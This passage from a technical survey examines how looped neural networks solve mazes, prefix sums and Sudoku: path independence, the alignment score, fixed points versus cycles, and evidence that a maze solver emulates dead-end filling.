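After one iteration the first bit is correct, but the second was computed from the first bit's old value, the third from the wrong second bit, and so on. A single error therefore travels the length of the string before it disappears. A network that made the smallest repair would change only the first bit. On a 48-bit string the two procedures could differ by dozens of iterations. Bansal and colleagues flipped only one bit at a time, so their results fit either procedure.

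### When a new input does not dislodge an old answer

On harder puzzles, a network does not always recover quickly when its input changes. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the Tiny Recursive Model, a small looped network that receives the puzzle at every iteration. On some puzzles, its state settles on a wrong answer and stays there despite further iterations or random changes to the state.

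Shi and colleagues changed the input instead, without retraining the network. They wrote tentative guesses into the puzzle as if they were given, or restated the puzzle in an equivalent form. The altered input could lead to a different answer from the same starting state. This raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles to 99.7% when the system had to choose its answer without a rule checker. The same networks reached 98.1% when given many more iterations on the original input.

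Whether the altered input rescued a run depended on the starting state and how long the alteration lasted. The method therefore restarts from the network's initial state for each new version of the puzzle. When the maze's end was moved, by contrast, keeping the old state saved time. A stored solution helps when it is mostly right, but a wrong one can keep the network stuck even though it receives the puzzle again at every iteration.

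Researchers can also withhold the input. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an experiment on Huginn, a looped language model with input injection, that cut off the input late in the run and left the state untouched. If the state stored what earlier iterations had computed, a late cut should not matter. The paper concludes that the state is a working memory whose content persists through all sixteen iterations because the input regenerates it at each one.

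Bansal and colleagues did not try cutting off the image after the network had solved a maze. This would show whether a finished path persists by itself or whether the network has to keep rebuilding it from the image. If the path survived, the state would be storing it without help from the image, which their own interventions can't establish.

### Settling, and what the state does after the answer appears

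Bansal and colleagues also measured how much the state changed from one iteration to the next:

Δφ(n) = ‖φₙ − φₙ₋₁‖.

In networks with input injection, the change in the network's state between iterations shrank as the run went on, while in networks without it the change grew by many orders of magnitude. The paper interpreted the shrinking changes as convergence to a fixed point, but in later tests networks of this kind often ended in a cycle of states even when they had solved the maze.

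The maze solvers with input injection behaved the same way when given images of random noise instead of mazes. A random image has no path to find, so shrinking changes don't show that the network has checked its solution and found it correct.

A correct answer also doesn't mean that the state behind it is finished. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested this on a released maze network that had been trained to avoid overthinking and whose answer always stayed correct once it had solved a maze. They froze the state at each pixel as soon as that pixel's answer appeared and let the rest of the network continue. The network then solved none of 32 mazes, but it solved all 32 when they froze each pixel four iterations later.

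Freezing a pixel's state once its answer was right did harm, so the next few updates must add something that the rest of the network needs. The state therefore contains more than the solution that the output head reads from it, even in a network that recovers from noise, zeroing and swaps.

Zhou and colleagues found the same delay in small looped transformers trained on a generalisation of prefix sums. A prefix sum modulo two can be computed by a machine with two states, even and odd, that switches state whenever it reads a 1. Their networks had to simulate machines with four to eight states, whose rules were included in the input. Each network computed one position per iteration. In networks that retained their answers well, freezing each position when its answer first appeared reduced accuracy on the last position from 100% to 4–6%. Waiting two to four more iterations before freezing restored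 accuracy.

These networks also allowed a much more precise swap than the one in the maze experiment. Zhou and colleagues took two inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols. At the eighth iteration, they replaced the state at the eighth position with the corresponding state from the other input, and changed nothing else. In all ten networks tested, and for all 237 pairs where the two inputs led to different results, all 24 remaining answers matched those for the input that supplied the state.

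The network received the recipient's own first eight symbols again at every iteration, but this did not correct the swapped state in time to affect those answers. The result is compatible with the recovery of the maze solvers, because a state can determine what a network computes next and still be corrected in later iterations. Zhou and colleagues read each answer at the iteration when it normally first appears, while Bansal and colleagues let the network run until the maze was solved.

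## Does the network end in the same place from every start?

Bansal and colleagues judged their swaps by the network's answers, and networks with input injection went back to solving the recipient's maze. But many states can produce the same answer, so the state may still have ended somewhere different from where it would have without the swap. Anil and colleagues compared the states directly and turned the swap into a score that can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

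A network is called path independent on an instance if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. The averaging network is path independent because every run ends at x. The network z → 2x − z is not, because different starts can lead to different cycles. With x = 8, it alternates between 0 and 16 if it starts at 0, but between 7 and 9 if it starts at 7. The definition permits cycles, provided every start leads to the same one.

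Anil and colleagues proposed that, among networks that have learned their training problems, the path-independent ones make better use of extra iterations. They compare these networks to a procedure that walks downhill in a single valley. It reaches the bottom from any starting point, so a harder case only needs more steps. They contrast this with a weather simulation, which depends on its starting conditions and doesn't forecast a given day any better when run for longer.

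### The Asymptotic Alignment score

In its simplest form, the score takes two instances, A and B, and four runs:

1. Run the network on A from a state of zeros, for long enough to settle, and call the end state a. Do the same for B to get b.
2. Run the network on A again, this time starting from b, to get a′. Run it on B starting from a, to get b′.
3. Measure how similar a′ is to a, and b′ to b, and average the two results.

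The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two states:

cos(a, a′) = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖).

The cosine of two states is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the states (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, although one is twice as long as the other.

Anil and colleagues chose the cosine because it doesn't depend on the length of the states. If two networks behaved identically except that one had states twice as large, a score based on distance would rate the one with larger states as less path independent. Three other measures of the difference in direction gave the same pattern of results. They also considered measuring how much the end state changes after a tiny change in the starting state, but this takes a lot of computation and covers only nearby starts.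 Swapping end states between instances takes little computation and tests starts that are far apart.

The end states for two different mazes may already point in similar directions, so the score may be above zero even when the network fails to recover. A score of 0.62 therefore does not mean that the network recovered on 62% of instances. The score also does not reflect how long recovery takes. A network that recovers in ten iterations and one that takes 400 can both score 1, so a high score does not show whether the network used the donor's solution at all.

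### Searching for a start that breaks the network

The score is based on only a few starting states, so a network could score well and still fail from others. Anil and colleagues therefore searched for adversarial starts, states chosen to make the network end somewhere else. For each instance, an optimisation algorithm adjusted the starting state up to 50 times, with no limit on how far the state could move. They tested 500 instances of each task, using 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

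| Network | Score, ordinary test | Accuracy, usual start | Score, adversarial start | Accuracy, adversarial start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path-independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path-dependent, prefix sums | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Path-independent, prefix sums | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

All four networks have input injection, meaning they receive the instance at every iteration, so input injection is not enough to make a network path independent. The path-dependent maze solver solved most mazes from its usual start, but the search found a start from which it failed on every maze.

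Part of this contrast may come from the length of the runs. The path-dependent maze solver ran for at most 12 iterations and the path-independent one for up to 500. A network that keeps 90% of its old state at each iteration would still have 28% of its initial error after 12 iterations, but practically none after 500. Anil and colleagues tried up to 60 iterations with the path-dependent network and chose 12 because it gave the best accuracy. Each network therefore ran at a setting that suited it, but the comparison does not show where the path-dependent one would have ended after 500 iterations.

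The adversarial starts are also a worst case, and an ordinary run may never reach them. For the path-independent networks, the failed search is strong evidence but not proof, because another search might find a start that this one missed.

### Training for and against path independence

Anil and colleagues found that, across many networks, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate when run for much longer than in training. This correlation held for mazes, prefix sums, recognising blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying features of a graph. But something else, such as a well-chosen learning rate, might improve both the score and the accuracy without either affecting the other.

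To test for a causal link, they took 12 prefix-sum networks and retrained them with one change at a time. The 12 covered every combination of two training depths (6 or 32 iterations), three learning rates, and the presence or absence of a common method for rescaling weights. There were three changes:

- **Random starts.** Half of the training examples started from zeros, as before, and half from random numbers.
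- **Random depth.** The number of iterations varied from one training step to the next, between 3 and 63 for six of the networks and between 32 and 64 for the others.
- **A penalty on alignment.** Each example ran from three random starts, and training penalised the network when the end states pointed the same way.

Random starts and random depth raised the scores and improved accuracy on both familiar and longer strings. The penalty lowered both the scores and accuracy. The penalised networks stayed close to the trend line relating score to accuracy in the original networks.

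These results support a causal claim better than the correlation does because each comparison holds the other training settings fixed. A lucky learning rate cannot explain why the same configuration improves with random starts and gets worse with the penalty. But the results do not fully isolate path independence, because each change could also affect accuracy in other ways. Random depth gave some networks up to ten times as many iterations in training, and the penalty adds a second goal that may interfere with learning the task. Still, it is hard to find one alternative explanation for all three results.

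Random starts had a striking effect on the networks trained with only six iterations. Some still did badly after six iterations at test time, but when the networks ran for much longer, they reached perfect accuracy on strings of the training length and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit strings. They had learned a process that leads to the answer from any starting state, even though six iterations were too few to complete it.

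Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tested random starts on harder problems in *Equilibrium Reasoners*. Training their looped solver from random starting states raised its accuracy on 30×30 mazes from 44.9% to 68.6%, and also adding a little noise at every iteration raised it to 82.2%. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, the same changes raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 86.4%. They report that the changes also made the networks more path independent. The benefit therefore extends beyond prefix sums, but its size depends heavily on the task.

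### Several end states for one instance

Some networks settle in different places depending on where they start. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped puzzle solver, can have both a correct and an incorrect fixed point for the same Sudoku. If the state reaches the incorrect one first, it can stay there for a long time or permanently.

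Shi and colleagues showed that the Tiny Recursive Model's answer also depends on its starting state by running it on the same altered puzzles from two different states. They took runs that had settled on a wrong answer and filled in one empty cell of the puzzle with a guess. When the network continued from its settled state, it kept the same wrong answer for 98.3% of the guesses. When it started afresh, it solved the puzzle for 445 of the 602 guesses that were consistent with the solution.

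A network can also be path independent for some parts of its state and not others. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to compute running products of permutations, a generalisation of prefix sums in which each symbol reorders a few objects. Halfway through a run, they replaced the states at the positions already solved with states from another input. In one network, the other input's results remained at 97% or more of these positions, while in another network 99% of them reverted to the original input's results. When they damaged single stored results in four networks, only one repaired the damage, which suggests that the second kind of network is rare.

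A network may have several end states, so developers can run it from several starts and choose among the results. Huang, Geng and Kolter therefore require only that most starts lead to a correct fixed point, not that the network have a single one. Running 128 random starts for each problem raised their maze accuracy from 88.9% to 93.0% and their Sudoku accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8%. They chose the answer from the run whose state was changing least at the end. This worked well in networks trained with random starts, but in the original network it could do worse than a majority vote, because some of the runs whose states were changing least had reached wrong answers.

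### Does agreement between starts predict a right answer?

Path independence and correctness often go together, although a network could go to the same wrong state from every start. Anil and colleagues measured alignment separately for each string in the prefix-sum networks trained with random starts. The networks mostly solved the strings on which their end states agreed and mostly failed on those where the end states disagreed. Disagreement could therefore serve as a warning sign when nobody knows the correct answer.

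Most of the disagreement came from runs whose states never settled and kept moving further away. These networks were path independent on nearly all other strings, so in this experiment the check mainly detected runs that failed to settle. It would be less useful for a network that settles on a wrong answer from every start.

Zhang and colleagues found that the score poorly predicts which networks will be accurate on longer problems. They trained three groups of 16 networks, varying only the random seed within each group. They computed the score on inputs of up to 32 symbols and compared it with accuracy on inputs of 64 and 128 symbols. The rank correlations were 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the networks exactly in order of accuracy. How much of a 32-symbol input a network solved within its usual number of iterations was a better predictor, with correlations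 between 0.58 and 0.90.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Anil and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways and included the longer problems when computing the score, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained in the same way and used only short problems to predict performance on long ones. Agreement on short strings does little to predict whether the network will still behave that way on strings four times as long.

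Zhang and colleagues also explain why any measurement of the end state has this weakness. Once a network reaches a fixed point, further iterations leave its state unchanged, however it got there. The end states of a network that worked through the input symbol by symbol and one that jumped to the answer could look equally stable. To tell the two networks apart, researchers have to examine the earlier iterations, when the answer is still forming.

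### Path independence does not require a fixed point

Shrinking changes in the state, from which Bansal and colleagues inferred a fixed point, are not enough to show that one exists. Suppose the state moves by 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on, always in the same direction. The steps shrink towards zero, but the total distance grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 iterations and 14.4 after a million. The changes may also shrink at first and then level off because the state starts alternating between two nearby points.

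Knutson and colleagues found that the maze solver usually alternates. They ran it on 100 mazes of each size and recorded the state at iterations 3,001 to 3,400, long after it had found the path. They did the same for a network that Anil and colleagues had trained with random starts and random depth to make it path-independent.

A state has 128 numbers for every pixel, so its movement is impossible to plot directly. Knutson and colleagues used a method from topology, the study of shapes, that needs only the distances between states. The method treats each of the 400 recorded states as a point with a small ball around it. As the balls grow, neighbouring ones merge. The method counts the separate clumps and the closed loops around holes. It ignores features that appear only briefly as the balls grow, because these are probably accidents of spacing.

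A run that has settled at a fixed point gives one clump, a run that alternates between two points gives two, and neither gives any loops. The method ignores the order of the states, so the counts alone would not distinguish alternation from 200 iterations at one point followed by 200 at the other. The size of each change does distinguish them, because every step of an alternating run is as long as the distance between the two points.

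The table shows how many of 100 mazes produced each pattern in the solver built by Bansal and colleagues.

| Long-run behaviour | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One loop | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two loops | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

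In the two-loop pattern, the state jumps back and forth between two loops while gradually moving around each. Fixed points occurred only on the smallest mazes, the size used in training. The network still solved every maze, so the cycles did not prevent it from finding solutions. In most mazes, its answers closely matched those of a simple procedure that fills in dead ends.

The answer can stay the same while the state changes because the output head reduces 128 numbers at each pixel to a choice between "on the path" and "off the path". Many different states therefore produce the same answer. Training rewarded the network only for correct answers, not for reaching a particular one of these states or for staying in one.

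### The network that always reached a fixed point

The network trained for path independence reached a fixed point on every maze, but it did not solve all of those larger than 59×59. The solver that cycled made no errors on these mazes, so a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a right answer. Knutson and colleagues conclude that a network's long-run behaviour has no visible connection with its accuracy, but they base this on a comparison of two networks. Because the cycling solver made no errors, its results can't show whether behaviour and accuracy are related within that network.

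The two networks also differed in how they ran. The solver that cycled repeated its block, while the other used Broyden's method, which searches numerically for a state the block would leave unchanged. This difference matters even for the network z → 2x − z. With x = 8, repetition from 0 alternates between 0 and 16 forever, while a procedure that solves the equation z = 16 − z finds the fixed point, 8, directly. The search procedure may therefore be as responsible for the consistent fixed points as the training is.

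Anil and colleagues had already seen this in a single network. They ran one of their maze solvers both by plain repetition and with Broyden's method. On many mazes, repetition ended in a cycle instead of the state that Broyden's method found. Accuracy was still 99.98% with repetition and 99.97% with Broyden's method, and the alignment score was 0.99 with both.

The failures on large mazes may also come partly from the search procedure. Broyden's method keeps a record of earlier steps, and the original code appears to have limited this record to 40 steps. Knutson and colleagues found that with this limit the network failed on every 49×49 maze. Raising the limit to 1,000 restored most of the network's accuracy but used much more memory. Running the network for 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 made no difference.

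### Comparing states after a swap when the network cycles

Cycles make it harder to tell whether a state has recovered. Consider a network that adds 0.1 to x if its state is at or below x, and subtracts 0.1 from x if its state is above it:

z → x + 0.1 if z ≤ x, and z → x − 0.1 if z > x.

The output head rounds the state to the nearest whole number. With x = 8, a run from 0 and a run from a donor's state of 100 proceed as follows:

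```
iteration        0      1      2      3      4
usual start      0    8.1    7.9    8.1    7.9
donor's state  100    7.9    8.1    7.9    8.1
answer, both          8      8      8      8
```

Both runs enter the same cycle after one iteration and always give the right answer, so the network is path independent. But the runs are at different points in the cycle, so a researcher who compared their states at each iteration would find a difference of 0.2 that never went away, and might conclude that the donor's state had a permanent effect.

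Two runs can end in the same cycle or loop but be at different points in it, so comparing only their final states can make them look different. For a two-point cycle, comparing the final state of one run with the last two states of the other and taking the closer match is enough. For a loop, the comparison has to include all the states each run visits. A rule that stops the network once its state stops changing also fails for a two-point cycle, because the state keeps alternating.

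Comparing answers avoids the difficulty, so the cycles do not affect the recovery times that Bansal and colleagues measured. The alignment score can also tolerate small cycles. In the mazes that Anil and colleagues examined, the states in a cycle differed by at most about 1.5% of their length. If two states differ by a fraction d of their length, the cosine between them is at least about

1 − d²/2,

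which for d = 0.015 is 0.9999. Two runs that were out of step would therefore still score almost 1. In a network with much larger cycles, the score could fall even though every start led to the same cycle.

Knutson and colleagues followed one run per maze, so their results do not show whether their cycling solver enters the same cycle from every start. The solver recovers from feature swaps, but this shows only that different starts lead to the same answer. Repeating their analysis after a swap would show whether the state also returns to the same cycle.

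### How much should developers care about fixed points?

Labovich counts a network as successful only if it reaches a correct fixed point, arguing that nothing else rules out overthinking. The maze results suggest this is too strict. A cycle also rules out overthinking if every state in it gives the right answer and nearby states return to it.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* that a drifting state's answer cannot change if the total distance the state has yet to travel is less than its distance from the nearest state with a different answer. A state that settles quickly can meet this condition. They then added a training penalty for any change in the state at the final iteration. When they removed the penalty from their Sudoku solver, small differences between states grew instead of shrinking, and accuracy on puzzles harder than those in training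 fell from 34% to 3%. Adding it to a network that learned to add binary numbers raised accuracy on harder sums from 12% to 88%.

Penalising only changes in the answer did not help. In that experiment, the answers became steady during training but the states kept changing, and the networks either failed on harder problems or lost accuracy when they ran for longer. Settling was also not enough by itself. One version of the Sudoku solver, which could not pass information along rows, columns and boxes, settled more firmly than any other version but solved no puzzles.

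Viakhirev and colleagues found no cycles in their own networks, which differed from the maze solvers in design and task. Their evidence is therefore about drift. It does not count against a stable cycle, because small differences shrink toward zero there as they do near a fixed point.

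## Which maze algorithm would recover in this way?

Whether the maze solver's state settles or cycles is weak evidence of how the network finds the path. Dead-end filling is the best-supported candidate. Its answers match the network's almost perfectly, but in its plain form it could not recover from a feature swap.

### How dead-end filling works

Find every open cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the end. Fill all of these cells in, as if they were walls, and repeat until there are none left. Here is the method applied to the 5×5 maze from the first section, with x for a filled cell:

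```
start        1 step       2 steps      4 steps
S . . # .    S . . # x    S . . # x    S . . # x
# # . # .    # # . # .    # # . # x    # # . # x
. . . . .    . . . . .    . . . . .    x x . . .
. # # # .    . # # # .    x # # # .    x # # # .
. # E . .    x # E . .    x # E . .    x # E . .
```

The method always works on a maze without loops. Filling a dead end never cuts the maze in two, and any loop-free maze of two or more cells has at least two dead ends. Filling therefore stops only when no dead ends are left except the start and the end. A loop-free maze with just two dead ends is a single corridor, so the remaining cells form the path from start to end.

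Each step uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours, so a block of convolutional layers could apply it to the whole maze at once. The number of steps depends on the length of the longest branch to fill, not on the length of the solution. In this maze, four steps are enough to reveal a path of eleven cells.

The filling method fails on mazes with loops because every cell in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so filling never starts there. The final picture contains the correct path, any loops, and the corridors that connect them to the path. A shortest-path algorithm would leave out the longer way round. The two methods therefore differ only on mazes with loops, and the training data had none.

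### Pictures of the answer forming

In February 2023, a researcher looking for small networks that plan used Bansal and colleagues' design to train a maze solver on 9×9 mazes. The researcher then ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted, for each of 40 iterations, how strongly the output favoured "on the path" over "off the path" at every pixel.

Judging from the pictures, the network seems to start by marking obvious dead ends as negative and the start and end as positive. These marks then spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading pauses until marks have arrived from all but one of the corridors. If any of them is positive, a positive mark continues into the remaining corridor; otherwise, a negative one does. The researcher learned only later that this resembles a known method, dead-end filling.

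The research post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* gives a shorter description. It reports that at each iteration such a network seems to discard every position with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal. This is exactly the method shown above. The version with positive and negative marks also keeps track of which corridors lead to the start or the end.

These pictures are valuable because they show the order in which the answer forms. But the procedure is one person's reading of a single run, and it has gaps. If the marks from the start and the end reach a junction before the mark from a long dead end does, the rule as described would send a positive mark down the dead end. The rule also doesn't cover a maze that already has marks everywhere, as it does after a swap.

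### Agreement on 143,000 mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They noticed that the network of Bansal and colleagues left a maze's loops in its answer. They then programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with the network's on about 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes. Where dead-end filling gave a wrong answer, the network usually gave the same wrong answer.

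The shared errors matter most here because a loop-free maze has only one right answer, so any network that solves it agrees with dead-end filling, however the network works. On mazes with loops, a network that used another method could have given a different answer. The two outputs differed on only about 1,700 mazes in total. Even if only half of the mazes had loops and every disagreement fell on those, the outputs would still agree on 97.6% of the mazes with loops.

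Some mazes with loops are better tests than others. To make loops, Knutson and colleagues started with a loop-free maze and opened each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability p. When p is close to 1, almost no dead ends are left, and dead-end filling leaves nearly the whole maze open. A network that marked every open cell as part of the path would agree with it. The most informative mazes have both loops and long dead ends, because a network has to remove the dead ends and keep the loops. Agreement was nearly perfect across the range of sizes and values of p, so it does not come only from the easy cases.

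The path-independent network that Anil and colleagues trained agreed with dead-end filling much less often. Its answers usually looked similar but had stretches of path missing, especially on large mazes and mazes with many loops. The comparison required every pixel to match, so a few missing pixels counted as full disagreement. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this network has also learned an approximate, but less successful, form of dead-end filling.

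They describe the better network as "emulating" dead-end filling, by which they mean that the final answers agree. A closer match would require the intermediate steps to agree too. Dead-end filling fills each branch from the tip towards the junction, so a network that matches it step by step should clear cells in that order, even if it covers several in one iteration. According to Knutson and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, provides some evidence that the maze solver's intermediate steps also match those of dead-end filling.

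### Where the match breaks down

Dead-end filling works however many corridors leave the start, because it fills the wrong ones like any other dead end, but the network's performance does depend on that number. The network had trained only on mazes whose start was a dead end, and its accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped to 72% when the start could be anywhere. The path-independent network's accuracy fell only to 94%.

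The drop to 72% probably understates the problem. Knutson and colleagues drew the new starts at random from the whole maze, so some were still dead ends, which the network handles well. If one start in six was a dead end and the network solved all of those mazes, its accuracy on the rest was about 66%. The figures come from 100 mazes of each size, so they could easily be off by several points, but accuracy also fell steadily as the start had more open neighbours.

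The mistakes were often in the starting cell or right next to it. The network may have learned a shortcut. In every training maze, the only open cell next to the start was on the path, so the network could mark that cell without solving the maze. This shortcut would fail in mazes where more than one corridor leaves the start. It would also fit with the share of failures staying about the same as the mazes grew, because a larger maze still has only one start. But it doesn't explain why large pieces of the path were sometimes missing.

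The network closely follows dead-end filling on mazes with loops, which it never saw in training, but fails on loop-free mazes that dead-end filling would solve. Testing only one of these changes would have been misleading. Knutson and colleagues limit their claim that the network emulates dead-end filling to mazes whose start is a dead end.

### Networks trained on mazes with loops

If the original network learned dead-end filling because it was the simplest method that fitted loop-free mazes, adding loops to the training data should push a network towards a different method. To test this, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different values of p.

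Very few loops were enough to make a difference. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 caused a sudden jump in accuracy across the test mazes, particularly for the design of Bansal and colleagues. A loop-free 9×9 maze has 16 walls that could be opened, so at p = 0.01 the chance that it has at least one loop is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15.

About 85% of the training mazes were therefore still loop-free.

Knutson (2025), in the thesis *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, takes the jump as a sign that the network switched to emulating a different algorithm. The later paper calls it only a possible sign of a switch, and reports that the new networks' answers were less consistent and hard to match to any algorithm. The new networks were also worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. Part of this decline may be due to the test itself, because larger mazes have more walls to open. At p = 0.01, about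 86% of 29×29 mazes contain a loop, compared with 15% of 9×9 mazes.

The training data alone also don't determine the algorithm. Knutson and colleagues trained a different kind of looped network, designed to run until it reaches a fixed point, on loop-free mazes only. It solved mazes with loops better than the other networks trained on the same data. Dead-end filling is therefore one of several procedures that a looped network can learn from loop-free mazes. This matters for combining the evidence because the 2023 pictures came from a newly trained network, Knutson and colleagues studied a released one, and two networks of the same design may not work in exactly the same way.

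### Two rules with the same answers

Could a network that works by dead-end filling recover from zeroing or a swap? The following worked example is an illustration, not a finding about the trained network. It uses a corridor from S to T with a dead end, d, attached at a:

```
S - a - b - T
    |
    d
```

The correct answer keeps a and b open and closes d.

**Rule 1** is dead-end filling written as a looped network. Its state marks each cell as open or closed. At each iteration, a cell becomes open if it is an endpoint or has at least two open neighbours, and closed otherwise.

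If every cell starts open, d closes at the first iteration because its only neighbour is a. The other cells stay open, which is the correct solution. If every cell starts closed, S and T open because they are endpoints, but a and b then have only one open neighbour each, so they stay closed and the network never opens any cell except S and T.

With S and T counted as open throughout, there are eight possible starting states:

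| Open at the start | Open after one iteration | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | a, b | Correct |
| a, b | a, b | Correct |
| a, d | a, b | Correct |
| a | b | Alternates between a and b |
| b | a | Alternates between a and b |
| d | a | Alternates between a and b |
| b, d | a | Alternates between a and b |
| None | None | Stuck |

Rule 1 recovers from only three of the eight cases. In the four alternating cases its answer is wrong at every iteration, whereas the trained maze solver's state can cycle while its answer stays right. Even one wrongly closed cell can prevent recovery. If a is closed and b is open, the next iteration reopens a but also closes b, because b had lost a neighbour.

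**Rule 2** stores messages between cells instead of marks on them. Each cell can send a message to each of its neighbours, meaning "there is an endpoint on this side". Writing m(u→v) = 1 when cell u sends this message to its neighbour v, the rule is:

m(u→v) = 1 if u is an endpoint, or if m(w→u) = 1 for some neighbour w of u other than v.

All other messages are 0. The output head marks a cell as open if it is an endpoint or receives nonzero messages from at least two neighbours. A cell on the path receives one such message from the direction of S and another from the direction of T, while a cell in a dead end receives only one, from the direction of the junction.

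The condition "other than v" prevents a message from returning directly to the cell that sent it. Without it, two neighbouring cells could keep each other's messages going forever, even with no endpoint behind either of them.

The corridor has four connections and so eight messages, each 0 or 1, which gives 256 possible states. Whichever state the network starts from, the messages from S to a and from T to b are 1 after the first iteration, and the message from d to a is 0. After the second iteration, the messages between a and b are also 1 in both directions. Now a and b each receive two 1s, and d can never receive more than one, so the answer is correct after two iterations from all 256 states.

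The same argument works for any loop-free maze. The correct message from u to v depends only on the part of the maze behind u. A dead end sends the correct message after one iteration, and correct messages then spread one cell per iteration, replacing whatever was there before. Recovery therefore takes at most as many iterations as there are steps in the longest route through the maze.

On mazes with loops, Rule 2 leaves the loops in its answer, just as dead-end filling does. A message that enters a loop travels all the way round, so every cell in the loop receives a message from each side. If the maze is connected, the final messages again do not depend on the starting state.

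### What comparing the answers would miss

The two rules give identical final answers on every connected maze, with or without loops, if Rule 1 starts with all cells open and Rule 2 starts with no messages. If Rule 2 leaves a cell open because it receives messages from two neighbours, the cell passes each neighbour's message on to the other. Each of those neighbours is either an endpoint or receives messages from this cell and from another neighbour of its own, so it is open too. Every cell that Rule 2 leaves open is therefore an endpoint or has at least two open neighbours, so Rule 1 (dead-end filling) never removes it. Conversely, any cell that dead-end filling leaves open lies on a path between the endpoints, in a loop, or in a corridor joining a loop to the rest of the maze. In each case it receives messages from two sides, so Rule 2 leaves it open too.

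A comparison like that of Knutson and colleagues would therefore show 100% agreement with dead-end filling for both rules, even in their errors, and adding more mazes would not help tell the two rules apart.

Comparing pictures of each step in an undisturbed run distinguishes the rules only for some starting states. If Rule 2 starts with every possible message switched on, each dead end stops sending its message at the first iteration, the next cell stops at the second, and so on. The picture at each step then matches Rule 1 starting with all cells open, except that Rule 2 is one iteration ahead. If Rule 2 instead starts with no messages, the path appears from the middle outwards, because the middle cells are the first to receive messages from both ends.

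A swap can distinguish Rule 1 from Rule 2 because the donor's path usually runs through different cells from the recipient's, so much of the recipient's path starts out closed. Rule 2 recovers from any state, but Rule 1 cannot reopen a long closed stretch. Bansal and colleagues' best network recovered fully from its swaps, so it cannot be using Rule 1, at least not a version whose state holds only one open-or-closed mark per cell.

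Zeroing is a weaker test here because a trained network could use zeros for either closed or open cells. If zeros stand for closed cells, Rule 1 gets stuck, but if they stand for open cells, zeroing gives Rule 1 the starting state it needs.

Bansal and colleagues moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, which doesn't distinguish between the two rules. The last two cells of the old path become a dead end, and both rules remove it within two iterations. Moving the end two steps further away would be more informative. Under Rule 1, the old end cell would close at the first iteration, because it would no longer be an endpoint and the next cell along would still be closed. The correct path would then never form. Rule 2 would extend the path as its messages updated to reflect the new position.

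### What recovery would miss

A network that recovers can't be running plain dead-end filling, but it could be running many other procedures, such as Rule 2 or a version of dead-end filling that reopens the whole maze whenever the stored path doesn't fit the current maze. The positive and negative marks in the 2023 pictures are closer to Rule 2 than to Rule 1, because a mark leaving a junction depends on the marks that arrived from the other corridors. But the network could recover only if those marks can be replaced, and an undisturbed run from the usual start provides no evidence of whether they can.

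A network could also recover perfectly without using dead-end filling. Suppose each cell stores an estimate of its distance from T. At every iteration, T sets its estimate to 0, and every other cell sets its estimate to one more than the lowest among its neighbours. The estimates become correct from any starting values of zero or more. The solution is then a path from S to T along which the estimates decrease.

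On loop-free mazes, this distance rule gives the same answers as Rules 1 and 2, and like Rule 2 it recovers from a swap. On a maze with loops, it finds a shortest route and leaves out the longer way round. The trained network leaves loops in its solution, which is evidence against the distance rule. No swap on a loop-free maze could have shown this.

The two kinds of test therefore rule out different algorithms. Comparing final answers can't distinguish Rule 1 from Rule 2, but recovery from a swap rules out Rule 1. The distance rule recovers just as well as Rule 2, but comparing answers on mazes with loops rules it out. Even together, the tests don't establish that the network uses Rule 2, because the network often fails on loop-free mazes in which several corridors leave the start, and all three rules solve those.

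Bansal and colleagues swapped features only on loop-free mazes, and Knutson and colleagues compared answers only in undisturbed runs. A swap on a maze with loops would combine the two tests. If the network follows something like Rule 2, it should discard the donor's path and return to an answer that still contains the recipient's loops.

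## Editing part of a plan in networks that play Sokoban

Researchers can test which features hold a network's solution by changing only those that seem to represent one part of it, then checking whether the network acts on the changed solution. This test is more precise than swapping the network's whole state, which cannot show which features hold the solution. Several researchers have run this test on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

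### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes, one at a time, onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

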